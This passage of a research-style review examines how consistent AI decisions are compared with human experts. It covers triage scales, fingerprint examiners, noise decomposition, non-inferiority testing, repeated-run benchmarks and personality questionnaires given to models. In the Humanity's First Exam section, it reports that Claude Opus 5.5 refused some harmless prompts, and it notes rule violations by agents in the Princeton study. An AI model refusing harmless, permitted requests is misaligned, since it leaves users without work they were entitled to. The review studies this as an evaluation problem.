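Triage nurses' work is closer to that of an ambulance service. The systematic review *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components* found 11 studies of whether different staff give the same patient the same urgency level. The reviewers rated nine low quality and one medium, and excluded the other. In one study, 31 nurses sorted ten written scenarios into the five levels of an Australian scale. They agreed 60% of the time on the most urgent level, 79% on the middle level and 39% on the least urgent.

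Later results are somewhat better. *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool* reports a Krippendorff's alpha of .78 for 69 nurses in four Swiss hospitals who each sorted 30 written cases. That is just below the .80 Krippendorff recommends, though 54 of the nurses felt confident or very confident using the scale on those cases. In *Comparison of Reliability and Validity*, two groups of nurses assessed the same 254 real patients, with a kappa of .69 on a Chinese scale and .73 on the Australian one.

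An ambulance service could not use these coefficients to set a limit on its system's flip rate, because they measure agreement between nurses and, like all such coefficients, depend on the mix of cases. The service would learn more by replaying a few hundred of its recorded calls to its own dispatchers some months later.

### Repeated moral choices

Some decisions have no agreed right answer, such as which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to make such choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 30 participants in one study and 82 in another. Each session had 60 pairs of hypothetical patients, including six pairs that were repeated every time with the layout changed. In the larger study, participants departed from their usual answer 1% of the time or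 less on three clear pairs, and 12% to 14% of the time on three contested ones.

These percentages are lower than flip rates, which measure how often a person gives different answers on two occasions. Someone who gives one answer 86% of the time and the other 14% has a flip rate of 2 × .86 × .14, or 24%. The average over participants is lower than 24%, because some of them never changed their answers and others changed often. Allowing for the published spread, the flip rate on the contested pairs was between about 17% and 21%. Comparing a model's flip rate directly with the 12% to 14% would hold the model to a stricter standard than people met.

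*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants changed 6% to 20% of their answers, depending on the pair of patients, and did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. By the end, some were considering fewer facts about the patients. Others changed their answers unpredictably, possibly because they were tired or inattentive.

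Keswani and colleagues therefore ask which changes a designer should treat as noise. A person who changes an answer after reflection may have improved it, and a baseline that counts such changes as errors makes people look noisier than they are. A fixed version of a model that keeps no memory does not learn between runs, so its answers cannot change for this reason. The distinction also matters for systems trained to follow human choices. Models fitted to the most changeable participants had prediction error rates 5% to 16% higher than models fitted to stable ones, and making the software more consistent would not settle which of a person's two answers it should follow.

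### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, gave these kinds of inconsistency names in *Noise* (2021). Noise is their term for unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be the same. Level noise is variation in people's average severity, as when one judge gives longer sentences than another across the board. Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases once average severity is set aside: a generally lenient judge may be unusually hard on repeat offenders. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgment of the same case from one time to another. The components add up as squares:

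system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

In one study the book describes, 208 US federal judges proposed sentences for 16 hypothetical cases, and the average was about seven years. Level noise and pattern noise were each about 2.4 years, which gives a total of 3.4 years because the components add as squares. A study that gives each judge each case only once cannot separate occasion noise from stable patterns, because both appear as an unexpected sentence in a particular case.

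Fingerprint examiners saw the same prints twice, which makes it possible to separate occasion noise from stable differences between examiners. The rate of disagreement on a two-way decision is twice the variance, so the share of system noise that is occasion noise equals the rate at which examiners disagreed with themselves divided by the rate at which they disagreed with each other. Ulery and colleagues put this ratio at about 70% for prints from different fingers. Most of the disagreement between examiners on those prints would therefore have remained even if they had all shared the same training and habits.

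Kishore's simulation of AI scoring included all three kinds of noise. Some models scored more harshly than others (level noise), models produced different rankings (pattern noise), and scores varied between runs (occasion noise). Level noise and stable pattern noise are by definition differences between judges, so a service that replaces 40 dispatchers with one model has neither. The flip rate measures the occasion noise that remains.

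Removing the differences between judges does not make the decisions more accurate. If the service picked one of its 40 dispatchers at random to handle every call, callers would no longer get different answers from different dispatchers, but the expected error would be the same, because each call would still go to a randomly chosen dispatcher. That person's severity and quirks would affect every caller. Using a single model likewise turns differences between judges into fixed errors. Callers are treated more equally, which has some value, but they are not necessarily treated better.

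### The human baseline as a limit

The case for a human baseline begins with the human inconsistency already present in hospitals, courts and ambulance services. If an AI system does the same work with no more inconsistency and no less accuracy, nobody is worse off on that account, and the service doesn't have to decide how much variance is tolerable in the abstract. A limit of zero variance would rule out systems that are more consistent than the people now doing the job.

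A system's flip rate should be compared with how often a single expert changes a decision, and its rate of disagreement with experts should be compared with how often experts disagree with each other. For fingerprint comparisons rated difficult, a limit on changed identifications would be 31% if based on how often one examiner changes a decision, but 45% if mistakenly based on disagreement between examiners.

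A service also has to decide how sure it must be that the system is no worse. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference and looks for evidence against it. A small test will usually find none, even if the system is considerably less consistent than people. A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the system is worse by at least a set amount, called the margin, and passes the system only if the data rule that out:

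pass if the upper confidence limit of (system's rate − human rate) is below the margin

Suppose dispatchers change 10% of their decisions when they hear a call again, and the service will accept a rate up to 2 percentage points higher from an AI system. The system passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is below 2 points. If the system is exactly as consistent as the dispatchers, the service would need to test the dispatchers and the system on about 3,500 repeated calls each for the system to have an 80% chance of passing. A margin of 1 point would require about 14,100 calls each, and a margin of 5 points about 570.

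A generous margin therefore takes much less testing, which is a reason to set the margin before anyone sees the data. Its size should depend on how much harm the extra changes would do, so missed cardiac arrests would need a smaller margin than ambulances sent unnecessarily.

### The tender-evaluation safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a human baseline to government tenders, where a bad decision can waste a lot of public money. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the existing process, two people score each bid independently and settle differences by discussion or through a third person. The pilot system replaces one of the two scorers with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which receives the bid and the scoring criteria.

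Tender scores have no correct answers to check against, so Lee and colleagues compared the AI with human reviewers. They had pairs of reviewers assess 200 synthetic tenders. Two humans were inconsistent with each other 3.0% of the time, and a human and the AI 2.8% of the time. In the safety case, they claim that the new process is no worse than the old one, because its inconsistency rate is 0.2 percentage points lower, and that the remaining inconsistency is acceptable, because the 2.8% rate is below a limit of 5% with 95% confidence.

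The 2.8% is the rate at which the AI and a human disagreed, and neither claim is about repeated runs. If two runs on one tender differ, at least one of them must also differ from the human's verdict, so the flip rate could be anywhere from zero to 5.6% (2.8% + 2.8%). To measure it, the testers would have to run the model twice on each tender.

The safety case also uses the 5% in two ways. Its general template describes a non-inferiority test, with a margin for the difference between the AI process and its comparator. The tender example instead compares the 2.8% directly with the 5%, which makes the 5% an absolute limit. An absolute limit is sensible, but it is a different test and does not use the human figure of 3.0%.

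A proper non-inferiority test would use the difference of −0.2 points. If each tender gave one verdict per pair of reviewers and the two rates were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3.5 to +3.1 points. The new process would pass with a margin of 5 points and fail with a margin of 2. But a 5-point margin would be very loose, since it would allow inconsistency of up to 8%, more than two and a half times the human rate. The data are compatible with the new process being about as consistent as people, but 200 tenders are too few to rule out an inconsistency rate twice the human one.

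In their template, Lee and colleagues accept "no statistically significant degradation compared to prior version" as evidence for a new version of a system. A test with few cases would meet that condition almost regardless of what the update had done. Even a proper non-inferiority test allows inconsistency to build up if each version is compared only with the previous one. With a margin of 2 points, five updates could add 10 points of inconsistency without failing a test. Comparing every version with the original human baseline would prevent this.

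### Objections to the human baseline

People may tolerate human inconsistency only because they don't know how large it is. In another example from *Noise*, underwriters at an insurance company priced the same policies, and two underwriters' prices typically differed by 55% of their average. The company's executives had expected about 10%. They had never accepted the higher figure, so it would have been a poor argument for accepting a machine that was equally inconsistent. Lee and colleagues take the existing process as the standard because procurement policy already accepts it, and they do not argue separately that 3.0% is tolerable.

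Defenders of the baseline can answer that rejecting a system leaves the public with the same inconsistent experts, which is a good reason to use a system that does better than the experts but a much weaker reason to accept their level of inconsistency. A system that matched the pathologists' biopsy figures for atypia would change its diagnosis on almost half of second readings. Elmore and colleagues point out that biopsies vary continuously from benign to malignant, and that the diagnostic categories impose boundaries on that range. Some of the inconsistency therefore comes from the categories, and a hospital might do more good by sending borderline slides to a second reader than by limiting how often a system may change its diagnosis.

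Another objection is that studies usually test experts alone, whereas colleagues often check their work, and a second reader is already normal in some places. In the fingerprint study, examiners wrongly excluded 8.8% of the matching pairs they compared. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a second examiner who did not know the first decision would catch 81% of these errors, reducing the error rate to 1.7%. If a laboratory replaced both examiners with an AI system that matched a lone examiner, the system would meet the human baseline, but the laboratory would make about five times as many of these errors as before.

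Other evidence favours having a second expert check a diagnosis or test reading. *External quality assessment (EQA) program* compared breast cancer marker tests in China and found that single readings agreed with reference scores 80.9% of the time, while readings that included a second opinion agreed 90.9% of the time. One of the German hospitals in the melanoma study requires two pathologists for every melanoma diagnosis. Its diagnoses differed from the expert panel's in 5.7% of cases, compared with 17.5% to 19.3% at the other hospitals with enough cases to compare. That hospital also used extra imaging and laboratory tests, so the two-person rule may account for only part of the gap.

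An AI system can also have a checker, and the tender pilot keeps one human reviewer, so the fair comparison is between the two whole processes, as Lee and colleagues intend. But the check works only if the reviewers are independent. In their trial, the AI and the human assessed each tender separately, whereas the system is described as a tool to assist the remaining reviewer with assessments and justifications. A reviewer who reads these before scoring may simply follow them. Inconsistency would then fall, perhaps to well below 2.8%, even though the process no longer had a second independent opinion.

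Experts also have some sense of when they need help. Haggenmüller and colleagues recorded how confident dermatologists were in their diagnoses before the biopsy. The expert panel disagreed with 18% of the diagnoses made with the highest confidence and with 71% of the few made with the lowest. An AI system with the same error rate would be harder to supervise if it gave no warning of likely errors. Disagreement between repeated runs can mark a case for review, but it can't reveal an error that the system makes every time.

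The last objection is that one model can repeat an error at every site that uses it, whereas human errors are partly independent. In the fingerprint study, five examiners made six false identifications between them, and no other examiner made the same ones. False exclusions were less independent, because some prints mislead many people. A second examiner would repeat a false exclusion an estimated 19% of the time, compared with about 9% if examiners' errors were unrelated. When the same examiners re-examined the prints months later, they repeated 30% of their false exclusions. A fully deterministic model would repeat all of its false exclusions at every laboratory that gave it the same prints.

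Supporters of AI reply that a shared error, once noticed, is easier to correct, because one update can remove it everywhere, while each examiner has to be retrained separately. But among 40 dispatchers, a colleague's different decision on a similar call may reveal a mistake, whereas 40 copies of one model will all make the same decision. A service that relied on a single model would therefore need another source of disagreement, such as a sample of calls that human dispatchers also decide without seeing the model's answer.

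## Experiments that run AI systems repeatedly on the same task

Retesting an AI system is far easier than retesting a fingerprint examiner, who needs months to forget the prints. Even so, most tests of AI systems run each task once, which measures accuracy but not the flip rate, or how often the answer changes between runs. Researchers who do repeat the runs must choose how to score them, and the same system can look nearly perfect under one scoring method and unusable under another.

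### Scores for repeated runs

Two common scores are pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If each run on a case succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Testers average these values over all cases. Researchers introduced pass@k in 2021 for models that write code, where a user can try several answers and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with a test of customer-service agents, which send every answer to a customer. The table shows both scores for System A, which always fails the same tenth of cases, and System B, which has a one-in-ten chance of failing any given case.

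| | System A | System B | A system that always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on single runs | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| pass@4 | 90% | 99.99% | 0% |
| pass^4 | 90% | 65.6% | 0% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |

A limit based on pass^k has to specify k, because pass^k falls as k rises. A system that is right 99% of the time on every call has a 96% chance of being right in all of four runs (pass^4) and a 37% chance in all of 100 (pass^100). Testers also need more than k runs for a good estimate. From n runs on a case, they estimate pass^k as the share of possible sets of k runs that contain no failure. With five successes in six runs, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%.

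A low pass^k can come from wrong answers or inconsistent ones. The outcome consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use, the average of (2p − 1)², measures only inconsistency. For a single task, it is 0 when half the runs succeed and 1 when they all succeed or all fail. The square equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is 1 minus twice the flip rate between success and failure.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website for the study, explains that an earlier formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five scored the same as an even split. The corrected formula describes the runs that took place and slightly overstates consistency when there are few of them. With five runs per task, a reader can recover the flip rate by subtracting the score from 1, halving the result and multiplying by 5/4.

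*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) rewords a task several times, scores the similarity of every pair of outputs from 0 to 1, and averages the scores. If identical decisions count as 1 and different ones as 0, the average is 1 minus the flip rate across wordings. The paper also includes a significance test whose null hypothesis is perfect consistency. With a large enough sample, this test would reject any system that ever changes a decision, so a service with a 2% limit on its flip rate would need to test against 2% instead.

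### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web and handle files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the model can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

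One group of researchers divided reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether repeated runs of a model produce the same outcome, involve similar actions and cost similar amounts. Robustness is how well the model copes with reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats. Predictability is whether the model's stated confidence matches its success rate. Safety is how often the model breaks rules and how much harm results.

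Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each its company's newest model in the study, were no more reliable than their predecessors. Models usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. They handled tool failures well, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely.

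Outcome consistency in the tracker's table ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Those scores mean that two runs of the same task had different outcomes about 28% of the time for the least consistent model and 8% for the most consistent.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. The scoring may also be part of the explanation, since a model that always fails counts as consistent. The least accurate model in the table succeeds 16.7% of the time and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while another succeeds half the time and scores 0.55. A model with 16.7% accuracy cannot score below 0.44, whereas one with 50% accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1. A service that chooses a small model for its consistency should first check whether the model consistently succeeds or fails.

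The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of the overall average, and the tracker's table shows why. The second-ranked model committed violations in about 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53, and still scored 0.97 for safety. Including that score would have raised the model's average from 0.86 across the other three dimensions to 0.89.

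Even when safety is reported separately, the score can still obscure severe violations because it is an average. A model that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, as does one that commits a minor violation in 4%. An ambulance service would need severe violations reported separately from minor ones.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, tested newer models on tasks that most people find easy. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 136 families of four prompts, each with an original and three variants that change the names, order or layout. The researchers ran 18 models six times on every prompt and used the results to estimate the probability that a model would answer correctly in all 16 runs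 on a family, four per prompt.

| Model | Single runs right | All four runs on a prompt right | All 16 runs on a family right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points on single runs and by 29.4 on the 16-run measure. If errors occurred at random, the 16-run figures would be far lower, at about 70% for Astra and 23% for Opus. Both models did better because each model's errors recurred on the same prompts. Astra resembles System A, since it got 97.8% of single runs right and was right on all four runs for nearly the same share of prompts.

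On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-run measure came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and the other half came from prompts that it got right on some runs and wrong on others.

Failing one prompt was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in the same family. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had only one failed prompt. An ambulance service that tested one wording of a call would therefore learn little about the other wordings.

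Different companies' models also tended to fail the same prompts. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, which had 78 failed runs out of 108. The other three had 11 failed runs in total. A service that used a second company's model to check the first would sometimes get the same wrong answer twice.

Some failures were refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer on 1.6% of runs, and without those refusals its 16-run score would have been 67.4%. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure because the prompts are harmless. A triage service might instead count it as an escalation if a dispatcher took over the call at once.

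These percentages don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed. They also had four people answer each original prompt and dropped any that fewer than three got right. People were right 90.8% of the time on the remaining prompts, but each person answered a prompt only once and nobody answered the variants.

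There is therefore no human figure for all 16 runs. If people's mistakes were random and independent, an accuracy of 90.8% would mean they got 16 answers in a row right about 21% of the time. But people might repeatedly get the same prompts wrong, as the models did, so a service cannot use 92.4% to claim that a model is more or less consistent than people.

Larger models generally did better on the 16-run measure than smaller models from the same company, with exceptions at Google and Anthropic. This is compatible with the Princeton result, because the 16-run measure requires correct answers, while a model that fails every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency.

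### Clinical triage and treatment

The triage experiment in *ALLMTS* (2026) is closer to the ambulance service's problem. It tested a system that decides how urgent a case is by selecting a clinical guideline and executing it. Over ten runs on each of 50 scenarios, the system gave the correct urgency every time for 47 scenarios and some of the time for the other three. A version that read the same guideline as a whole, without executing it, was almost as consistent but was right on all ten runs for only 43 scenarios.

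A comparison system that searched the web changed its answer at least once on 13 of the 50 scenarios. This share, which *ALLMTS* calls a flip rate of 0.26, can rise but not fall as a tester adds runs. If the answers to each of the 13 scenarios varied between two levels of urgency, between 5% and 14% of pairs of runs gave different answers. A service comparing suppliers would need to check that the suppliers calculated their flip rates in the same way.

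*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports results for several decision models, which return a choice and the probability of each option, on three runs of the same 1,273 questions. Depending on the model, 92.3% to 100% of questions received the same answer in all three runs. Luna Decisions, one of the models at 100%, was right on 89.1% of questions in each run, so it repeated the same wrong answers on about one question in nine.

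Consistency is harder to score for treatment decisions, because two runs can fail in different ways. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that order tests and medications through simulated hospital records. They ran two small open models on 50 tasks, five times at each of two temperatures, and compared the orders across runs as well as the benchmark's pass or fail verdicts.

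At a temperature of 0.7, the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, placed at least one order on 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26, the model placed an order on some runs but not others, and on 28 it recorded a different dose, test or other clinical value. The model failed 22 of the 43 tasks on every run, so a tester who looked only at pass or fail results would have seen no variation on those tasks. At a temperature of 0.05, the orders still differed on 11 of the 21 tasks where the model placed any.

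Both models were weak, passing between 18% and 31% of runs. The percentages above would probably be lower for a leading model, and Bellibatlu and colleagues do not generalise from them. But any model could act differently on two runs and still receive the same verdict. For example, a triage system that wrongly queued a caller with chest pain on one run and sent the caller to a pharmacy on the next would fail both times, and its score would not reflect the difference.

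A model that performs well can get nearly the same overall score on every run while its individual answers change. In *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered sets of clinical questions five times, and the standard deviation of its overall score was at most 0.4 points. Yet it gave the same set of answers on all five runs for only 30% to 75% of questions, depending on the question set.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports two runs in which GPT-5.4 screened the same 1,131 publications for a literature review. It found 261 of the 316 relevant publications on the first run and 262 on the second, but the runs disagreed on 94 publications, including 29 of the relevant ones. If the publications had been emergency callers, the service's overall statistics would have looked stable, even though 29 callers who needed help would have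 been identified in only one of the two runs.

### Air traffic control and military crises

Pilots repeat a controller's instructions aloud so that the controller can catch mistakes. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could judge these readbacks. They wrote 1,000 readbacks, of which 700 contained an error, such as a climb to flight level 350 instead of 250. The other 300 were correct, though 200 of them had harmless differences such as filler words. The study reports one score per model at temperature zero, so it measures errors and sensitivity to wording but not flip rate.

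GPT-4o mini rated 459 of the readbacks as less dangerous than they were, about two-thirds of those with errors. Another model, qwen-plus, underrated 49. The two models scored almost the same on a separate test of extracting the content of instructions. A limit on overall errors would therefore not have distinguished them, although GPT-4o mini was about nine times as likely to underrate a danger. Adding rules and examples to the prompt reduced the number of readbacks GPT-4o mini underrated to 49 as well.

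Chang and colleagues also changed how they score partial errors. When a model misheard "descend flight level 240" as 250, a weighted average of the scores for the instruction's parts was still 0.68 out of 1. They switched to a geometric mean, which multiplies the part scores together, and the result fell to 0.02. One critical mistake can therefore bring the whole score close to zero, just as one failed run makes a task count as failed under pass^k. The new scores correlated better with air traffic controllers' judgments than standard scores did (.68 compared with .44).

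*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by asking them to advise a president during a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. The study collected 20 answers at a time, at a temperature of 1, and scored how much each pair differed in meaning. All five models gave substantially different advice from run to run. In one answer, GPT-4 recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops. In another, it recommended spending $200 million on automated defences and authorising flares and sound cannons.

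According to the study's abstract, rewording can cause more inconsistency than random sampling, but the detailed results support a narrower claim. When the researchers kept the meaning the same and set the temperature to zero, rewording caused about as much variation as sampling at a temperature of 0.2, and much less than sampling at 1. For most models, changing the countries, the crisis or the model's role caused about as much variation as sampling at a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8. These models are now well behind the leading ones, so these amounts are weak evidence about current systems.

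### Errors as bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated whether models fail by making the same mistake repeatedly or by doing something different each time. They used a standard decomposition:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. The researchers calculated the share of error that comes from variance. When outcomes are yes-or-no and errors are squared, System B has an error of 0.10 on each case, with 0.01 from bias and 0.09 from variance, so variance accounts for 90% of its error. Variance accounts for none of System A's error.

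In the experiments, models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini answered most questions at least 30 times, on subjects from science to programming. Variance accounted for a larger share of their error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was also true among answers to the same question, where the share was larger in the longer half although accuracy was similar in both halves. The pattern is therefore probably not due only to hard questions needing more reasoning.

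Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, the share of errors that came from variance fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Humanity's First Exam fit the pattern for easy questions, since it failed few easy prompts and failed most of those every time.

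Hägele and colleagues expect future failures on complex tasks to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A limit on variance, though, should depend more on the amount of variance than on its share of the total error. A model with an error of 0.10, half of it from variance, is less consistent than one with an error of 0.02, four-fifths of it from variance, because the first has a variance of 0.05 and the second only 0.016. A regulator who limited the share could reject the second model and accept the first, even though the second has less error and less variance.

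### What reduces variance

Many providers let customers choose how much a model reasons before it answers. On Humanity's First Exam, raising this setting from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's 16-run score from 63.1% to 80.5%, and raising it from low to maximum increased Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 35.3% to 67.6%. Gemini 4 Neon did not improve. Even a little reasoning helped Gemini 3.6 Flash, which scored 8.0% with none, 36.6% at the low setting and 44.7% at the high one. The benefit depended heavily on the task. Gemini 4 Carbon gained 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3 on visual ones.

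Hägele and colleagues separated the effect of the reasoning setting from the link between longer reasoning and more variance. A higher setting slightly reduced the share of error from variance for most models, probably because the models had more chance to correct themselves. At any given setting, an unusually long answer was a sign of inconsistency. An ambulance service could therefore choose a high setting and still have a human check calls that led to unusually long reasoning.

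Deterministic computation removes variation between identical runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues got identical results on every run when they used their own hardware and always chose the highest-scoring token. Some rented models are also highly repeatable. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that when the researchers sent each of 50 questions twice to five rented decision models, four made the same choice both times on every question, and the fifth did so on 96%. Fifty questions are a small sample, since a model that changes its choice on 5% of questions would still show no changes in about 8% of such tests.

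Taking a majority vote over several runs can reduce both inconsistency and errors. If a system is right 90% of the time on a case and its runs are independent, the majority of five runs is right 99.1% of the time, and the flip rate falls from 18% to 1.7%. The gain depends on how often the system is right on that case.

| Chance that one run is right | Chance that a majority of five is right |
|---|---|
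| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 99.1% |
| 60% | 68.3% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 31.7% |
| 0% | 0% |

Voting moves each case towards the system's more common answer, so it increases errors on cases that the system usually gets wrong. It does little to make answers more consistent on closely balanced cases. If the system gives its more common answer 60% of the time, taking the majority of five runs reduces the flip rate only from 48% to 43%.

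A real system is likely to make both random and consistent errors. Suppose that one is 90% accurate and that half its errors are consistent, so it always fails on 5% of cases and its other errors are spread randomly across the rest. A majority vote over five runs would raise its accuracy to 94.9%, but no number of runs would raise it above 95%. Hägele and colleagues found the same kind of limit when they averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, as variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same.

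A majority vote is not always the best rule, because one kind of mistake may be much worse than the other. An ambulance service could send a crew if any of five runs recommended it. If each run independently missed a cardiac arrest 10% of the time, all five would miss it once in 100,000 cases. But if each run also had a 5% chance of recommending a crew unnecessarily, the combined system would send one unnecessarily 23% of the time. In the literature review, keeping every publication that either run selected found 276 relevant ones instead of about 262, but left 548 to read instead of about 500. Both runs missed another 40 relevant publications.

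Votes also have to be taken before the system acts. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent working in the real world usually cannot go back and try again. For example, a majority vote across five runs can decide whether to give a drug, but only if no run has already given it.

Repeated runs can also show when to ask a person. If a service ran System B twice and passed every disagreement to a dispatcher, the dispatcher would handle 18% of calls, and in another 1% both runs would be wrong and nobody would notice. A system that reports probabilities may give a similar warning from a single run. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the model Jev graded the same answers five times and changed about 3% of its verdicts on chemistry answers. All the changes were to answers whose average probability of meeting the standard was within 0.1 of the 0.5 cut-off, so a reviewer could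 have found them by checking the close cases.

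## Personality and value tests given to AI models

Repeated runs show how a system behaves on the cases a tester has chosen, but an ambulance service also needs to know how its system will behave on calls unlike any in the test. If the system had a stable trait, such as caution, a tester could measure that trait and use it to predict decisions in untested situations, and a regulator could set a limit on the trait. Researchers have looked for traits in AI models by giving them the questionnaires that psychologists give to people.

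### How a model answers a questionnaire

A typical questionnaire is a list of statements, called items, which people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The questionnaires that researchers use most often on models measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). A program sends the model the items, tells it to reply to each with only a number, and averages the numbers for each trait.

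*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) explains what reliability means for such tests. Test-retest reliability is high if the same version of a model, with the same settings, gives the same answers when a prompt is repeated. Parallel-form reliability is high if its answers stay the same when the wording or layout changes but the meaning doesn't. Internal consistency requires compatible answers to different items about the same trait, and some models fail this by agreeing with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

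A good Big Five test has test-retest coefficients of .76 to .84 when people retake it after eight weeks. A model's coefficient is not directly comparable, because people change over eight weeks and a fixed model does not. At a temperature of zero, a model's coefficient will be nearly perfect, but Lin warns that this setting may be the least representative of ordinary use.

Lin considers evidence of reliability valid only for the version tested, though some scores do persist after an update. In one study Lin describes, GPT-3.5 Turbo's Big Five scores stayed stable for about four months across two versions, although prompts that assigned the model a character could shift them.

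### Repeated questionnaires

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires, with 157 items in total, on personality, moral values, thinking style, social dominance and sadistic impulses. Each model answered the whole set five times in English and five times in Chinese, at the provider's default settings and with no memory of earlier answers. They prompted the models to answer from their "usual stable tendencies".

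Most models gave similar answers each time, as measured by both test-retest and intraclass correlations. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were among the most consistent, while Kimi-K2 was less so. The answers also differed enough between models that software trained on four of the five repetitions correctly identified which model had produced the fifth about 84% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing.

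These intraclass correlations, like other reliability coefficients, depend on the mix of items. A model that always endorses fairness and always rejects cruelty will get a high coefficient even if its answers to less obvious items vary. They also leave out any item that a model failed to answer in all five repetitions. After up to five attempts per item, models left 13.3% unanswered. The share was 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, so the coefficient for DeepSeek covers less than two-thirds of the items.

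*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested newer models on a related task, in which each model answered a survey in the roles of 30 different people and repeated this 20 times. The intraclass correlation ranged from .52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to .93 for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two others, with a median of .87. Of 31 models, 23 matched or exceeded a human reference figure of .78. However, the true variance in this test comes from differences between the 30 roles, so the coefficients measure how consistently a model plays a role, not whether it has a personality of its own.

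### Changes of wording, language and situation

A trait limit concerns differences between situations, so a tester has to change the conditions to find out whether a model would meet it. Repeating the same items under the same conditions cannot show this.

Shao and colleagues found that models' profiles differed between English and Chinese. In Chinese, models generally scored higher on respect for authority, loyalty and dominance, and lower on fairness, agreeableness and emotional stability. The size of the shift varied between models and was smallest for GPT-5.4. Software trained on English answers could still identify models from their Chinese answers up to 78% of the time, so part of each profile was consistent across the two languages. Part of the shift may come from the translated items, which may not mean exactly the same thing as the originals. Even so, an ambulance service that took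 calls in both languages could not assume that a trait measured in one would hold in the other.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested smaller changes. They gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism (22 items), racism (8 items) and morality (30 items), with five runs each at default temperatures. Then they reworded the items, reversed the order of the answer options, or replaced the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark. The table shows the share of answers on the racism questionnaire that stayed the same.

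| Model | Items reworded | Options reversed | Colon replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | .65 | .90 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .88 | .62 | .93 |
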